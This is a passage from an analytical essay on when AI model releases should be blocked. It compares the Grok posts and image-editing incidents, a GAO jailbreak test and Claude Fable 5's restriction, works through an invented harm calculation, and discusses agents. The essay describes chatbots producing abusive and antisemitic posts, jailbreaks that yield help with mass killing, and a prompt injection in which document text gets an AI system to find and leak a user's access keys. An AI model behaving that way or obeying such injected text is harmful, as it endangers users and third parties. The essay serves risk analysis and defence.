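| Grok's posts, July 2025 | X users, under xAI's instructions | One post or leading question | Readers, Jewish people and a woman it seems to have misidentified | None | xAI changed the instructions, but copies survive | xAI stopped the public bot's text for a time |
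| Grok's images, early 2026 | X users | One short request | The women and children in the pictures | Substantial, since users needed no editing skill | X changed the feature, but copies survive | X restricted it, and two countries blocked Grok for a time |
| GAO's test, 2026 | Investigators | Under 12 hours | Nobody | Not measured | A real attack could not have been | Companies said they had improved their safeguards |
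| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Amazon's researchers | A manual process with several steps | Nobody known, but users lost access | Little or none, according to Anthropic | Anthropic added a classifier | The US restricted it, and Anthropic withdrew it for 18 days |

These decisions don't match the severity of the possible harm. Tay and the public Grok bot stopped writing within a day of their worst posts, although the posts didn't enable anyone to do anything new. GAO's results concerned mass killing, but the companies responded with updates. One likely reason is that everyone could see Tay and Grok failing, whereas GAO's investigators worked in secret.

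The argument for blocking release fits Grok's image editing best. X's users were bound to make abusive requests, any tester could have tried them first, and the company could prevent the harm by switching off one feature. The argument fits Grok's posts of July 2025 nearly as well. xAI and its critics disagree about whether the instructions or the model caused those posts, but the public bot was unfit for release either way.

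BlenderBot 3 is a much weaker case for blocking release, because its users had agreed to the risk and Meta was trying to learn from them. It is unclear whether Fable 5's output was harmful at all. Willison (2026) agrees with the security expert Katie Moussouris that the restriction was absurd, because security flaws are the most important bugs a coding model can fix. We can't decide the GAO cases without knowing how much the chatbots helped.

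### A rare attack and a common insult

Narayanan and colleagues compare safety failures to two older problems, social media moderation and software security. Moderators miss harmful posts all the time, and a single miss usually does little damage, whereas one security failure can be catastrophic and permanent. Which kind of failure matters more depends on how often it happens multiplied by how bad it is.

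The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a private chatbot has 100 million conversations a month and insults the user in 0.1% of them. Each month, 20 people try to get its help with a mass killing. In 5% of these cases, a jailbreak gives them something they couldn't have found elsewhere, and in 0.1% of those, the extra help turns an attack that would have failed into one that kills 100 people. Suppose also that one death is as bad as 10 million insults.

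| | Insults | Mass killing |
|---|---|---|
| Occasions a month | 100 million | 20 |
| Chance of harm on each occasion | 0.1% | 5% × 0.1% = 0.005% |
| Expected harmful events a month | 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Harm per event, in insults | 1 | 1 billion |
| Expected harm a month, in insults | 100,000 | 1 million |

The chatbot causes an attack about once every 83 years on average, but the attacks account for ten times as much expected harm as the insults. The company would see thousands of insults on its first day and would probably never see an attack, so a team that set priorities by user complaints would work on the smaller problem.

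The result depends heavily on how often the jailbreak gives people a new capability. If it did so in 0.5% of cases instead of 5%, the two harms would be equal, and if it never did, the expected harm from attacks would be zero. This is why the controlled comparison missing from GAO's test matters so much. The result also depends on the weight given to a death, and some philosophers deny that any number of insults could be as bad as one death.

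The calculation also shows whether a remedy is worth using. Suppose a classifier would prevent nine in ten of these attacks and refuse 0.05% of conversations, about the share that Anthropic's 2026 classifiers flagged. It would remove 900,000 units of expected harm but cause 50,000 refusals, a good trade unless the average refusal was at least as bad as 18 insults. So in this example the harm is preventable in the sense the argument depends on, and releasing the chatbot without the classifier would be hard to defend.

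### A public bot, a private chatbot and an agent

Insults do much more harm when a bot posts them in public. Suppose a bot on a social network writes only a million replies a month, 0.1% of them are abusive, and 1,000 people read each one. The 0.1% is close to the share an automatic scorer found among Grok's public replies. People would read the bot's insults a million times a month, which is as much expected harm as from the attacks in the example. Such a bot also reads hostile posts all day, and people who never chose to use it can see its answers.

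The remedies for a public bot are fairly easy to apply. The operator can check every reply before posting it, and not tell the bot to match the tone of a thread. The four premises therefore give a good reason to block a bot from posting in public if a few posts can turn it abusive, but not to block the same model everywhere.

The risk of insults alone is a poor reason to block the release of a private chatbot for adults, because the user can close the window and nobody else has to read the answer. This reasoning doesn't cover children, who can't accept the risk as BlenderBot 3's adult users did, or serious crime, whose victims are outside the conversation.

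A company that runs a private chatbot can look for misuse across a user's whole history, which AI as Normal Technology considers much easier than judging requests one at a time. Such monitoring reduces users' privacy. Anthropic required business customers and others to accept 30 days of data storage for Fable 5 so that it could study jailbreaks, and says the policy has hurt it with customers. Monitoring also protects people only if the company reacts in time, and in GAO's tests the reaction came too late.

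An agent is a model that can take actions, such as sending emails or changing files. Kevin Walsh of GAO told Cybernews that a chatbot can plan a holiday, while an agent could book it. In cybersecurity, he said, agents are already "doing the thing". An agent can therefore cause damage before anyone has read its output, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does nothing until a person acts on it.

Schneier, a security expert, takes the strictest position on agents in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*. He describes an attack in which text in a document gets an AI system to find a user's access keys and leak them. He writes that there are "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" and wants people to stop and think before deploying any agent. Narayanan and colleagues, who worry little about jailbroken chatbots, agree that safety training is a very dubious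 main defence for a model that can read someone's email.

The figures for Sonnet 4.6 show how hard the risk is to estimate. If every attack independently had an 8% chance of success, half of all attackers would succeed within about nine attempts, and nearly all would succeed eventually. According to manveerc, the actual rate with unlimited attempts was only 50%, so some tasks in the test must have been much harder to attack than others. Even so, 50% is far too high for an agent that can empty a bank account.

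An operator can make an agent acceptable even if its model can be broken, by keeping it away from private data, stopping it from reading text by strangers, or requiring a person to approve anything irreversible. Each limit makes the agent less useful, and an agent that needs approval for important steps can't fully replace a person. But the argument for blocking release applies fully to an agent with none of these limits, because a single hostile message could cause lasting harm to someone who did nothing wrong.
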